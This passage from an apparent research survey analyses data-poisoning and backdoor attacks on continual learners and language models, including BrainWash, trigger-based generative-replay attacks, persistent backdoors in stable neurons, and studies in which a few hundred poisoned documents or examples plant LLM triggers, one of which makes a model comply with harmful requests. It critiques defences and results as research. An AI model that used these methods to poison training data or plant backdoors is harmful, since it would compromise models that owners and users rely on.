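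The cautious attacker also caused more forgetting than the reckless one in nine of the 30 comparisons. The reckless attacker optimises only for forgetting, so it could not do worse on the substitute images if both attackers had solved their optimisation problems exactly. The reversals suggest that the one-step solution is rough, though some may be chance. Random noise at $\epsilon = 0.1$ apparently raised EWC's last-task accuracy on miniImageNet by 7.4 points, so differences of a few points mean little.

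### What the information about old tasks adds

For EWC on CIFAR-100, Abbasi and colleagues compared the substitutes with real data from the earlier tasks. Forgetting was 5.2 points without an attack, 23.6 with substitutes made from the classification loss alone, 28.8 with the full inversion method and 28.2 with real images. Access to the old data would therefore have given this attacker no measurable advantage over the full inversion method.

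They also tried three batch attacks on the same learner:

| Poison in the last task | BWT | Last-task accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −5.2 | 68.3 |
| DeepConfuse | −19.4 | 10.0 |
| Unlearnable Examples | −21.4 | 3.7 |
| MetaPoison | −22.9 | 35.3 |
| BrainWash, reckless | −29.1 | 25.5 |

Unlearnable Examples is the error-minimising noise of Huang, Ma and colleagues, and DeepConfuse trains a network to generate harmful noise. Both are designed to spoil learning of the data they alter. Even so, Unlearnable Examples caused two thirds as much extra forgetting as BrainWash. Apparently, a learner forgets a lot just from fitting strange images, and aiming the noise at the old tasks adds the remaining third. MetaPoison came even closer to BrainWash in extra forgetting and did less harm to the new task. Its usual objective concerns the label of one image, and the main text has no description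 of what replaced it.

The attack got somewhat weaker as the victim learned more tasks. With CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks of five classes, poisoning the 10th task caused 17.5 points of forgetting, and poisoning the 20th caused 14.0. Unpoisoned learners forgot about 1 to 2 points. Abbasi and colleagues attribute the decline to the poisoned task being a smaller share of all the training data, but the earlier data is gone by then and can't dilute the poison. A more likely reason is that the same amount of noise has to damage 19 tasks instead of nine.

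In another test, BrainWash split CIFAR-100 into five tasks and poisoned different shares of the last one. Forgetting increased with both the poisoned share and the noise limit. The paper reports that even a small share had some effect.

### Replay buffers

For replay, Abbasi and colleagues switched to class-incremental learning with a single head and a buffer of 1,000 stored images, about 11 per old class. They used the reckless attack at $\epsilon = 0.3$ on experience replay (ER), which trains on stored and new images together, and on ER-ACE, a variant in which new classes disturb the features of old ones less. Cells again show BWT, then last-task accuracy.

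| Attack on the last task | ER | ER-ACE |
|---|---|---|
| None | −18.9 / 71.2 | −9.8 / 80.1 |
| BrainWash with inversion | −23.1 / 53.8 | −16.6 / 55.1 |
| BrainWash, attacker can read the buffer | −27.7 / 49.5 | −17.0 / 55.9 |

With inverted images, the attack added only 4.2 points of forgetting for ER and 6.8 for ER-ACE, compared with 23.9 for EWC. Abbasi and colleagues conclude that the attack remains effective, but their replay test has no random-noise comparison. Random noise of the same size added 7.0 points for EWC, so the optimised noise may have done no better than random noise in the replay test. The replay and EWC tests also differ in more than the buffer, so the buffer may not explain the whole gap.

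Sharshar, Kummari and Guizani (2026), in *Amnesia*, report much more damage. In their test of BrainWash against ER on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to 25.5% and forgetting reached 75.4 points. An unattacked ER learner in their main results had 50.4% accuracy and 55.1 points of forgetting. This is hard to count as a replication, because they describe the comparison as task-incremental with two classes per task, and guessing would then score about 50%. An average of 25.5% makes more sense if the network had to choose among all ten classes.

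In their own attack, an insider controls which stored images the learner replays, without altering the training images. The insider favours classes with a high recent loss but keeps the mix of classes close enough to normal to pass an audit. One version lowered ER's accuracy from 50.4% to 29.3%. A buffer may therefore protect against BrainWash but still let someone with access to the replay software attack the learner.

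### Why one step is enough

A victim that uses EWC adds a penalty whose gradient for parameter $i$ is $\lambda F_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)$. When training on the new task begins, $\theta_i = \theta_i^*$, so this gradient is zero. The victim's first step on the backbone is therefore the same fine-tuning step that the attacker simulates, for any $\lambda$ and $F_i$.

The simulation becomes less accurate after that, and the victim takes many more steps. The published code trains the victim for 20 epochs in batches of 16, which is about 6,000 updates if each CIFAR-100 task has 5,000 images. The penalty limits how far the poison can move the parameters, but every batch contains poisoned data and no old data. Abbasi and colleagues varied $\lambda$ and found that a stronger penalty weakened the attack only slightly but considerably reduced the victim's overall performance.

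The poison also may not need to push the weights in a very precise direction. Random noise and Unlearnable Examples both cause forgetting without any information about the old tasks. Peng and colleagues found that ordinary updates already lean towards the directions that hurt old tasks most, so noise may cause much of the forgetting by making the weights move further. Abbasi and colleagues used one unrolled step in all their experiments, so it is unclear how much more steps would help.

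### Where the attack should fail

Without the victim's model, the attacker can't do either step. PACOL's black-box attacker trains a surrogate on a sample of the old task instead, but BrainWash is meant for attackers who have no such sample. Knowing only the architecture wouldn't help much, because inverting an untrained network reveals nothing about the old tasks.

The attack also depends on the victim's parameters when training starts. The attacker computes the noise at the victim's current parameters, but as Pawlak and colleagues point out, a data supplier may not know when the victim will use the data. If the victim learns another task first, both the substitutes and the gradients are out of date. MetaPoison's staggered surrogates could make the noise less sensitive to the change in parameters, though the attacker would have to guess what the victim learns in between.

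Larger replay buffers should weaken the attack further, because they supply more gradients that protect the old tasks. Pawlak and colleagues found that a buffer of 2,000 clean images almost completely protected earlier tasks from their corruption attack on CIFAR-10. With every image in the third task blurred, final accuracy on the first two was 74.7%, compared with 73.9% without an attack. Blur is much cruder than BrainWash's optimised noise, which might still do some damage.

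Their defence saves the network before each task and restores it if the detector flags the task as suspicious, so it would completely undo BrainWash if the detector flagged the attack. BrainWash alters every image, as did the corruptions that the detector caught 80% of the time, but nobody appears to have tested the detector on BrainWash.

The effect on a single-pass learner is also unknown. Abbasi and colleagues motivate the attack partly with very large models, whose computing costs limit repeated passes over the data, but the learners they attack make 20 passes. The one-step simulation is most accurate at the start of training, so some of the damage might occur early. Measuring forgetting after each epoch would show how much of it does.

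## Attacks that damage tasks still to come

BrainWash and PACOL damage tasks that the victim has already learned. Other attacks cause harm after the poisoned task has ended, so the attacker has to supply the poison before the training that does the damage.

Kang and colleagues published an attack of this kind in 2023, in which the victim model learns the poisoned task normally but forgets it when the next task begins. In July 2025, Pawlak and colleagues reported damage to tasks that come after the poisoned one, and Kluss and Bunzel did so in August 2026.

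### Wrong labels that lose their triggers

The victim in the 2023 attack uses generative replay, with a separate generator for each task. Each generator trains only while its task is current, so the attacker has one chance to poison it.

The attacker adds triggers to some images and mislabels those images. The classifier learns to associate the wrong labels with the triggers, so it still classifies ordinary test images correctly. After the task, the victim has only the generator's imitations of the data. If the imitations include the triggers, the next classifier learns the same backdoor and still classifies ordinary images correctly. But if the generator drops the triggers and keeps the wrong labels, the next classifier trains on ordinary-looking images with wrong labels.

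If a task has 1,000 images, then in the main experiments about 250 would have a trigger and a wrong label, 150 would have a trigger and the right label, and 600 would be unaltered and correctly labeled. When the images are replayed without triggers, about a quarter have wrong labels and nothing distinguishes them from the rest.

Most triggers don't work for this, because generators copy them too well. A generator easily reproduced a small white square. It also reproduced squares, triangles and circles in random colours at random positions. Kang and colleagues therefore turned to the input-aware backdoor, which Nguyen and Tran had published in 2020. It uses a network $B_{y'}$ that computes a different trigger for every image $x$ and wrong label $y'$. The poisoned image is $x \odot B_{y'}(x)$, where $\odot$ multiplies the two pixel by pixel. The attacker trains this network together with a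 surrogate classifier $C$ to minimise

$$\sum_{(x,y)\,\in\,\tilde D_t\,\cup\,\hat S} \ell(C(x), y)\;+\;\lambda_{\text{div}} \sum \frac{\|x-\hat x\|}{\|B_{y'}(x)-B_{y'}(\hat x)\|}$$

Here $\tilde D_t$ is the poisoned data for the current task, $\hat S$ contains generated examples of earlier tasks, and $\hat x$ is a second image from the current task. The last term is large when two different images get similar triggers, so it pushes the triggers apart.

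For each task, the attack runs as follows:

1. The attacker starts from the surrogate classifier of the previous task and generates examples of earlier tasks with surrogate generators.
2. With probability $\rho_b$, an image gets its own trigger and a random wrong label. With probability $\rho_c$, it gets a trigger made for another image and keeps its right label, which teaches the classifier to ignore triggers that don't belong to the image. Otherwise it stays as it is.
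3. The attacker updates the classifier and the trigger network, then repeats step 2 on the next group of images.
4. The attacker hands over the poisoned data and trains a new surrogate generator on it, for use in the next task.

Nearly all of this attack comes from the batch method. It adds only the surrogate generators and the replayed examples, to imitate the victim's training more closely. The attacker never optimises for forgetting, which Kang and colleagues consider infeasible before the next task arrives, and instead relies on the generator to drop the triggers.

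They reject gradient matching because the attacker must know the target in advance. This reason is not quite convincing, since the task they want to damage is the current one and the attacker has its images. A better reason is that gradient matching takes effect as soon as the victim trains on the poison, so accuracy would drop while the owner could still test the task and replace its data.

### How much the victim forgot

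On split MNIST, accuracy on each current task stayed close to 100%. When 25% of the images had a trigger and a wrong label, accuracy on past tasks fell to around 25% as soon as the victim model started the next task. With 15% it fell to about 30%, but with 5% it stayed above 70%. The attacker therefore needs to poison a large share of the task's data, and also adds triggers to another 5% to 15% of the images without changing their labels.

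One result does not fit this pattern. In a separate test at the 5% level, with a surrogate classifier whose architecture differed from the victim's, accuracy on past tasks fell from 90% to 35%. A worse surrogate should not double or triple the damage. Kang and colleagues present the test as evidence that the attack works without knowledge of the architecture, but it may mainly show that results at this budget vary a lot between set-ups.

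In another experiment, the victim learned ten types of clothing and then ten digits, using the same ten labels for both. After the second task, accuracy on clothing was 66% with clean replay, 17% under attack and 14% with no replay. The attack therefore cancelled nearly all the benefit of replay. It also worked on a different kind of generator, a variational autoencoder, where accuracy on clothing fell to 27%. On split CIFAR-10, accuracy on past tasks dropped to 0%, the same as without replay. Clean replay had protected these tasks less well than on split MNIST, so the attack had less accuracy to remove.

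The wrong labels can expose the attack. The triggers are hard to see, since each may change only 5% of an image's pixels, but a person can still recognise the digit and notice that its label is wrong. An owner who checks ten random images would find at least one wrong label 94% of the time if 25% of the images are mislabelled, and 40% of the time if 5% are.

### Do lost triggers explain the forgetting?

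Kang and colleagues tested in two ways whether the generator drops the triggers. First, they trained detectors that recognised images with triggers 97% of the time and applied them to the generator's output. The share of generated images with a white square was almost the same as in the training data. With input-aware triggers, the share was much lower. Even when 90% of the training images had one, only 40% of the generated images did.

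In the second test, they trained a generator on data in which 25% of the images had triggers and wrong labels, then trained a new classifier on the generator's output. They tested this classifier on real images with triggers. Its error rate was 100% for the white square and zero for the input-aware triggers, so the input-aware backdoor had disappeared.

This result supports the claim about triggers but causes a problem for the rest of the explanation. If wrong labels without triggers were enough to ruin a classifier, this one should have made many errors too. Taken at face value, its error rate of zero means it learned the task perfectly from the poisoned replay.

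After the fifth task of split MNIST, Kang and colleagues compared the label of each generated image with the prediction of a classifier trained on clean data. The two disagreed for 24% of the images, so most of the wrong labels had survived. But the right label was the most common for every digit. It appeared on 95% of the images that the clean classifier recognised as 0s and 64% of those it recognised as 9s, the lowest share for any digit. A classifier that learned the most common label for each kind of image would therefore get nearly all of them right.

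The forgetting therefore seems to depend also on something else, probably the new task's data. The poisoned generator turns some of the triggers into noise and produces visibly worse images. A classifier trained on real images of new digits and noisy imitations of old ones might learn to classify any real-looking image as a new digit, including real test images of old digits. To check this, one could train the victim on equally noisy imitations with correct labels. If accuracy fell as much, the wrong labels would matter less than the image quality.

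Filtering the replayed data did not help much. Kang and colleagues used a one-class support vector machine on the classifier's internal features. This filter easily removed clean images with flipped labels, but when it removed 15%, 25% or 35% of the poisoned replay, accuracy on past tasks still fell below 50% on split MNIST and to almost zero on split CIFAR-10. They did not test neural cleansing, a defence that searches a trained model for one pattern that sends every image to the same label. Nguyen and Tran had already found that neural cleansing misses input-aware triggers, because no single pattern works on every image.

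The attack should fail against a learner that replays stored examples. Stored images keep their triggers, so the next classifier learns the backdoor again, but its accuracy on ordinary images doesn't suffer. A generator that copied its training data faithfully enough would give the same protection. Kang and colleagues attribute the loss of triggers to the generators' limited capacity, so better generators may weaken the attack.

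Learners that store examples are still vulnerable to Amnesia, a 2026 attack by Sharshar and colleagues that targets the choice of images to replay. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the accuracy of ER-ACE from 65.2% to between 32% and 34%, depending on how the attacker limited the change in the mix of classes.

### Blurring a single task

Pawlak and colleagues study an attacker who has only the data for one task and cannot see the model. The attacker therefore has nothing to optimise against, and instead applies an ordinary image corruption, Gaussian blur in most of the experiments, while leaving the labels correct.

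In one version, the attacker blurs every class in the task. In the other, called "bait", the attacker blurs half the classes and leaves the rest sharp. The network can then tell some classes apart by their sharpness, so it needs to learn less about what the objects look like.

The table shows percentage accuracy on clean test images at the end of training. The attacker poisoned the third of five tasks on CIFAR-10 and the fourth of six on TinyImageNet. In joint training, the network trains on all the classes together. LwF stands for Learning without Forgetting.

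| Learner and data | Classes blurred | Earlier tasks | Poisoned task | Later tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training, CIFAR-10 | None | 93.4 | 93.6 | 92.4 | 93.1 |
| | All | 94.1 | 0.1 | 93.1 | 74.9 |
| | Half | 93.8 | 46.2 | 92.7 | 83.8 |
| LwF, CIFAR-10 | None | 62.3 | 50.2 | 63.9 | 60.5 |
| | All | 59.1 | 39.9 | 65.4 | 57.8 |
| | Half | 43.8 | 41.9 | 50.2 | 46.0 |
| EWC, CIFAR-10 | None | 11.6 | 20.0 | 24.0 | 18.2 |
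| | All | 15.0 | 4.2 | 29.5 | 18.6 |
| | Half | 3.7 | 16.7 | 24.9 | 14.8 |
| LwF, TinyImageNet | None | 23.0 | 47.3 | 65.9 | 41.3 |
| | All | 12.5 | 23.3 | 58.6 | 29.7 |
| | Half | 17.5 | 33.9 | 62.0 | 35.1 |

Pawlak and colleagues conclude that poisoning has more severe consequences in continual learning than in joint training. This is true for accuracy on the other tasks, which joint training protects completely, but not always for total accuracy. Blurring the whole task lowered the joint learner's total accuracy by 18.2 points and the LwF learner's by only 2.7. The joint learner almost never recognised sharp images of the two blurred classes, probably because only those classes were blurred in training and it had learned to recognise them by the blur. A continual learner trains on the task alone, where every image is blurred, so blur doesn't help it tell the classes apart.

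The strongest evidence of harm to later tasks comes from the bait attack on LwF, which lowered accuracy on the last two tasks of CIFAR-10 by 13.7 points. Blurring every class raised that accuracy slightly for the same learner. Pawlak and colleagues suggest that bait is worse for later tasks because the network learns a false rule, but on TinyImageNet the full blur did more harm, lowering accuracy on the later tasks by 7.3 points, compared with 3.9 for the bait.

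EWC's accuracy on later tasks did not fall on CIFAR-10 and changed by less than a point on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 result means little, because EWC reached only 18.2% accuracy on clean data and so had hardly learned the ten classes.

It is also unclear whether the LwF learner learned the later tasks less well. In one run, the attacker blurred class 4 and left class 5 sharp. By the end of training, the network almost never predicted class 4 and predicted class 5 far too often. All test images are sharp, so a network that associates sharpness with class 5 will assign images from other tasks to it. Part of the damage may therefore come from these wrong class 5 predictions, which the owner might be able to fix by adjusting that class's score. Testing each later task with only its own classes as possible answers would separate this effect from poorer learning.

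Stronger protection against forgetting can shift the damage from later tasks to earlier ones. When Pawlak and colleagues raised LwF's penalty from 1 to 10 on CIFAR-100, the loss on earlier tasks grew from 3.1 to 7.1 points, while the loss on later tasks shrank from 12.6 to 7.4. They attribute this to reduced plasticity, which also limits what the network learns from poisoned data. That explains the smaller loss on later tasks better than the larger loss on earlier ones. A stronger penalty also preserves more of the earlier knowledge, so the attack has more to destroy.

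This attacker needs control of almost every image in the affected classes. On CIFAR-100, blurring 80% of the images in half of the task's classes did much less damage than blurring all the images in those classes. Error-minimising noise has the same limit. Very light blur had almost no effect on other tasks, and using several corruptions in the same task usually harmed other tasks less than using one. Poisoning the first task did the most damage to the rest of training, but the owner usually has more control over that task than over later ones.

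The buffer of 2,000 clean images protected later tasks as well as earlier ones. It did not protect the poisoned task, where blurring every class lowered final accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 74.8% to zero. Training with a clean buffer resembles joint training, and the damage had the same pattern in both. The buffer was clean because the attacker poisoned only one task, a guarantee that Pawlak and colleagues call unrealistic.

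### Detecting a bad task and rolling back

To decide whether to restore the network saved before a task, Pawlak and colleagues measure how far training on the task has moved its internal activations. For each layer $l$, the owner averages the activations over the task's images, before and after training, and takes the distance between the averages:

$$v_l = \big\|\bar a_l^{\text{after}} - \bar a_l^{\text{before}}\big\|_2, \qquad c_l = v_1 + \dots + v_l$$

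The sum $c_l$ grows from layer to layer, and it grows faster for a poisoned task. The owner measures this as the angle of the line from the first point to the last. With $L$ evenly spaced layers, it is

$$\beta = \arctan\frac{c_L - c_1}{L-1}$$

Suppose a network has four layers. If a clean task moves each layer by 1, the running sums are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the angle is 45 degrees. If another task moves the first layer by 1 and the others by 2, the sums are 1, 3, 5 and 7, and the angle is 63 degrees.

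The owner sets the alarm level $\alpha$ by training on one early task, assumed to be clean, several times with different random seeds. Each run gives an angle, and $\alpha$ might be the highest of these angles or a percentile of them. Any later task with $\beta > \alpha$ counts as poisoned. The table shows the results, in per cent, for four alarm levels. The interquartile range is the spread of the middle half of the angles.

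| Alarm level | Clean tasks flagged | Fully blurred tasks caught | Half-blurred tasks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest angle | 2.2 | 80 | 60 |
| 90th percentile | 2.2 | 85 | 70 |
| Highest angle minus the interquartile range | 8.9 | 95 | 70 |
| 75th percentile | 20.0 | 95 | 80 |

The paper says 92% of the tasks in its test set are clean, but its reported percentages fit 45 clean tasks and 20 poisoned ones, which is 69% clean. If so, a detector that never raised an alarm would score 69%, not 92%, and the overall accuracies at the highest-angle setting (92.3% and 86.2%) are better than the stated mix makes them look.

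Each detection rate comes from only 20 poisoned tasks of one kind, so a single task changes it by five percentage points. In a stream of 100 tasks with eight half-blurred ones, a cutoff at the 90th percentile would catch about 5.6 of the eight and discard two clean tasks. A cutoff at the 75th percentile would catch about 6.4 but discard 18 clean tasks. Most owners would probably prefer the 90th percentile, because the model never learns a discarded task.

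A clean task that differs a lot from earlier ones may also move the activations unusually far and cause a false alarm, and these tests used only groups of ten classes from CIFAR-100. An attacker could also raise the alarm level for the rest of the stream by poisoning the task used to set it. The detector has apparently not been tested on triggers with wrong labels, which are meant to leave the current classifier looking normal.

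### Learning blockers

Kluss and Bunzel tried to stop a model from learning a particular task, which they call the victim task. They call data that does this a "learning blocker". They report 4,480 runs, covering six attacks and unattacked runs for comparison, though the rows of their table add up to 4,500. Each task contained a single class, so the model learned the ten MNIST digits or the ten CIFAR-10 classes one at a time. The learners were iCaRL, ER-ACE and DER, which adds a new feature extractor for every task and freezes the old ones.

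Two of the attacks swap data between tasks. In the label exchange, the attacker might label every 2 as a 9 before the model has seen any real 9s. In the image exchange, the attacker might replace every image of a 2 with an image of a 9 and keep the label 2.

The other four change pixels with projected gradient descent, a standard way to make a trained network misclassify an image. The attacker copies the victim's model, trains the copy further and takes repeated small steps on the image:

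$$x \leftarrow \text{Proj}\left(x - \epsilon\,\frac{\nabla_x J(x, y')}{\|\nabla_x J(x, y')\|_2}\right)$$

$J(x, y')$ is the loss for the label $y'$ of another task, $\epsilon$ is the step size, and the projection keeps the image within a fixed distance of the original. The "attraction" attacks use the version of the image with the lowest loss, which the network treats most like an image from the other task, and the "repulsion" attacks use the version with the highest loss. Both kinds of attack can alter the victim task's own images or those of the task just before it.

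| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Data the attacker alters | Accuracy on the victim task |
|---|---|---|
| Label exchange | Every label in the task before | Lower for all three learners, by up to 40% for DER |
| Image exchange | Every image in the task before | Higher or nearly unchanged for DER, partly lower for the others |
| Attraction | The victim task's images | Near zero for all three |
| Repulsion | The victim task's images | Near zero for all three, with one exception |
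| Attraction | Images in the task before | Unchanged for DER, mostly slightly lower for ER-ACE, mostly higher for iCaRL |
| Repulsion | Images in the task before | Mixed, with drops of up to 10% and some large gains |

Altering the victim task's own images is therefore by far the most effective method, but it is not an attack on future tasks. The damage appears as soon as the model has trained on the altered data, as with error-minimising noise.

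The near-zero accuracy is also hard to interpret. Attraction and repulsion have opposite aims but gave almost the same result, so the direction of the change may not have mattered much. A comparison with random noise of the same size would help, but Kluss and Bunzel do not report one. They set the distance limit at 6. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, each value in an image at this limit would typically change by about 28 brightness levels, more than three times the limit in the benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues. They also report that the attacks altered fewer than half of the 5,000 images in each task. If the other images stayed clean, a network should have been able to learn the class from them.

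When the attacker altered the preceding task instead, the attraction and repulsion attacks mostly failed to block learning of the victim task. Under the attraction attack, ER-ACE did slightly worse in five of the eight pairs of tasks, but in another pair its accuracy rose by more than 20%. iCaRL improved in five of the eight. The clearest damage was to the altered task itself, where the repulsion attack lowered accuracy by up to 70%.

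Kluss and Bunzel give their attacker the information about the future that Kang and colleagues said an attacker would lack, so missing information does not explain the failure. The attacker trains the copy of the model on the altered task and then on the victim task, which requires the victim task's data in advance, along with the model and the learning method. Kluss and Bunzel justify this access to the data by arguing that someone may already have collected the data for a later task but not yet used it. For example, a hospital might hold scans of a newly described cancer before it updates its diagnostic model.

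The method makes poor use of this knowledge. The gradient shows how to change the copy's prediction for an image, which is useful for fooling a finished model, but not how training on that image would affect the next task. An attacker with the future data could simulate both stages of training and differentiate through them, as in the bilevel attacks. Kluss and Bunzel did not try this, though it would be a much better test of whether a small change to one task can block another.

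The two exchange attacks can do more damage to a later task, and the label exchange requires only the later task's label. On MNIST, the label exchange lowered iCaRL's accuracy on the victim task by up to 62 points. This makes sense because iCaRL classifies by the average of each class's stored examples. If the examples for "9" were a mixture of 2s and 9s, the average would lie between the two digits. The image exchange did much more damage between distant tasks than between neighbouring ones, and accuracy fell by 60 points when the attacker placed images of the last digit in the first task.

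Both exchanges are easy to catch because they alter an entire task. A person who looked at a few images would see 2s labeled 9, or 9s labeled 2. Software can also detect a label that appears before the task it belongs to. Kluss and Bunzel had to work around automatic checks in Avalanche, the continual-learning library they used, before they could run the label exchange. They leave exchanges that affect only a small part of a task to future work.

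## Whether poison survives later training in classifiers and language models

A backdoor is useful to an attacker only if it still works in the deployed model. Between poisoning and deployment, a continual learner may train on several clean tasks, and a language model usually goes through further stages of training. The clean data in this later training might overwrite the backdoor, or might leave it intact because none of that data contains the trigger.

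### False memories

In *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners* (2020), Umer, Dawson and Polikar planted backdoors in networks that use EWC. The attacker puts a small grey square on 1% of a task's training images and gives those images a false label. Later, the attacker adds the same square to test images from an older task. The network misclassifies them as if it had forgotten that task, but still does well on images without the square. The attacker needs access to some training data and to the test images, but not to the model.

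The victim networks learned the five tasks of permuted or split MNIST. The attacker targeted task 1 and poisoned tasks 2 to 5, tasks 4 and 5, or only task 5. Umer and colleagues report accuracy on task 1 with the square on 10%, 25% or 50% of the test images, so the drop depends partly on how many images the attacker marks. Accuracy on the marked images alone is more informative, so the table gives that figure for every case, in per cent, calculated from the reported results. In one case, accuracy was 97.97% with no marked images and 68.64% with half of them marked, so the network got 2 × 68.64 − 97.97 = 39.3% of the marked images right.

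| Poisoned tasks | Permuted MNIST, unmarked | Permuted MNIST, marked | Split MNIST, unmarked | Split MNIST, marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 | 98.0 | 39.3 | 98.6 | 53.6 |
| 4 and 5 | 98.0 | 82.8 | 98.3 | 53.7 |
| 5 only | 98.1 | 84.7 | 96.4 | 53.9 |

On split MNIST, poisoning one task was enough for the backdoor to work. Task 1 has only two classes, so a network that gave every marked image the same label would also get about half of them right. On permuted MNIST, the backdoor was weak unless the attacker poisoned all four later tasks.

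Umer and colleagues argue that the network will not forget the false information, because EWC protects it like any other knowledge. Their experiments do not test this claim, because the attacker always poisoned the last task and no clean task followed. The protection may be weak, because EWC averages a parameter's importance over all the examples in a task. A parameter that matters only for the 1% of images with the square gets about a hundredth of the importance it would have if it mattered as much for every image.

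*False Memory Formation in Continual Learners Through Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger* (Umer and Polikar, 2022) extended the attack to generative replay and to harder datasets, including CIFAR-10. The trigger was invisible to the eye, and 1% of a single task's data was again enough. Replay could help such a backdoor survive, because if the generator copies the trigger accurately, as Kang and colleagues' generators did with a white square, every later task includes new poisoned examples.

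### Backdoors in stable neurons

In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024) poisoned the first of the five split CIFAR-10 tasks and left the later tasks clean. They tested three existing backdoors: a fixed patch, a trigger that varies between images, and a clean-label attack with a faint pattern. With Learning without Forgetting, the attacks succeeded 75%, 74% and 73% of the time on average over the five tasks, and weakened as the network learned more.

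Guo and colleagues conclude that existing backdoors do not persist. Their example is a picture of a dog on which all three attacks had failed by the fourth task. However, the attacks' average success rates were above 60%, the most a backdoor could average if it stopped working completely at the fourth task. The triggers must therefore have kept working on many other images.

The paper proposes two stronger attacks, and both need more than control of the data. In the blind task backdoor, the attacker slips altered code into software that the victim uses for training. The code adds triggers to a few images and changes the loss to

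$$\ell = L(x, y) + \lambda\, L(x^+, y^+)$$

where $x^+$ is an image with the trigger and $y^+$ the attacker's label. An additional constraint limits the damage to earlier tasks. This attack succeeded 92% of the time on average in the comparison above, but the altered code runs during every task. The victim therefore never trains without poison, and the result is not evidence that a backdoor survives clean training.

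The latent task backdoor is a better test. The attacker controls the training of one task, and all later tasks are clean. During that task, the attacker uses the Fisher information, which EWC also uses to measure importance, to find the neurons that matter most for the task. The attacker then stores the backdoor mainly in those neurons by adjusting their weights while training on images with the trigger.

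This attack succeeded between 82% and 95% of the time across six continual-learning methods, two networks and three image datasets. In a ten-task test on newsgroup posts, with the backdoor in the first task, the success rate averaged 93.4% and was lowest in the last task, at 85%. With EWC on the ten tasks of permuted MNIST, the success rate stayed between 81% and 97% and fell by less than 1.4 percentage points per task, so the backdoor fades slowly.

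The choice of neurons seems to explain this. Guo and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with A-GEM, a replay method that also restricts updates to protect earlier tasks. Over the later tasks, the weights of 200 important neurons changed by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.36 for 200 random ones. When the attacker stored the backdoor in random neurons, it failed from the second task onwards.

This seems to conflict with Peng and colleagues' finding that ordinary updates tend towards the directions that hurt old tasks most, but A-GEM's restrictions may explain the difference.

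Later data barely changes the important neurons, so an attacker would want the trigger stored there. But someone who only supplies data cannot choose where the network stores it, and Guo and colleagues did not try to steer it into those neurons with specially designed images.

### Language models that read most text once

A language model learns mainly during pretraining, by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Pretraining uses most of this text about once, so it resembles single-pass learning.

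In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of text was 20 tokens per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest model. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the data. Each document contained some ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appears.

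The study covered 72 models, with three runs of each configuration. At every model size, the attack succeeded with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100. Success was measured by the rise in perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 meant noticeably garbled text, and successful attacks raised perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest one.

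Using 20 times as much clean data did not make the poison far weaker, as it would have if the poison worked like outliers in a batch average. A likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so training on it has little influence on how the model responds to the trigger. The attacker also gets around the limits of a single pass, because the model reads each poisoned document only once but all 250 train it to do the same thing.

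The largest model did not need more poisoned documents than the smallest, even though they were about a billion tokens apart on average in its training data, compared with 48 million in the smallest model's. This suggests that the effect of each document does not fade quickly. However, larger models may also learn more from each document, which would hide some of the fading.

Souly and colleagues then tested whether the arrangement of the poison matters. They resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from about halfway through its original run. The new backdoor made the model switch from English to German. They varied the share of poison in a poisoned batch, from 10% to 50%, and how often such batches appeared. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples.

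However, the attacker needed more poisoned samples when they were packed densely into a few batches. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. If so, an attacker would need fewer poisoned examples against a single-pass learner that updates after every example than against one that groups several poisoned examples into each update.

The amount of clean training before the poison made no clear difference. Four fully poisoned batches were enough for a high success rate whether training resumed from the checkpoint at 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 batches.

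Clean training after the poison slowly weakened the backdoor. Over at least 1,700 further steps, the attack's success declined at different speeds for different poison mixtures, though all had worked almost perfectly at first. In one test, the model initially also reacted to some phrases that only resembled the trigger. Clean training soon corrected this but left much of the real backdoor in place, which would make the backdoor harder to discover.

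These tests of persistence are short. A run of 1,700 steps is about 1% of Pythia's original pretraining. The main experiment does not include a long clean period either, because the last of 250 randomly placed poisoned documents comes, on average, when only 0.4% of training is left.

### Order matters more in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller dataset. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters, in a single pass. The backdoor made it comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger. For $n$ training examples, of which $\beta$ are poisoned, they fitted the following curve to the success rate:

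$$\text{success rate} = 0.86\; n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

According to this curve, reaching an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples when $n$ is 1,000 and about 34 when $n$ is 100,000. Other curves could fit the data as well, but the number of poisoned examples needed clearly grows much more slowly than the dataset.

Their experiment with GPT-3.5-turbo comes even closer to strict online learning, because it updated the model once per example and never repeated an example. The model needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to switch languages more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000 or 100,000 examples. With 1,000 examples, raising the learning-rate setting from 1 to 16, which makes each update larger, reduced the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20. OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning method, so outsiders don't know what an update changes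 inside the model.

The attack on Tk-Instruct described earlier relied on repeated passes, but enough different examples of a backdoor can take their place.

The order of the data mattered much more here than in pretraining. When the poison came first, clean fine-tuning mostly removed the Llama backdoor, and the attack's success rate fell almost to zero after 100,000 clean examples. When the poison came last, 100 poisoned examples worked well at a constant step size but not when the step size shrank towards the end. Wang and Chaudhuri found the same dependence on step size in linear classifiers. Spreading the poison evenly through the data worked best, and a supplier can get this without controlling the order if the victim shuffles the data.

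A batch of 20 poisoned examples had some effect when placed at the start of fine-tuning, even though clean data followed, but none when placed at the end. Souly and colleagues suspect that the earlier clean data had moved the model to a state where the backdoor was harder to learn.

### What post-training removes

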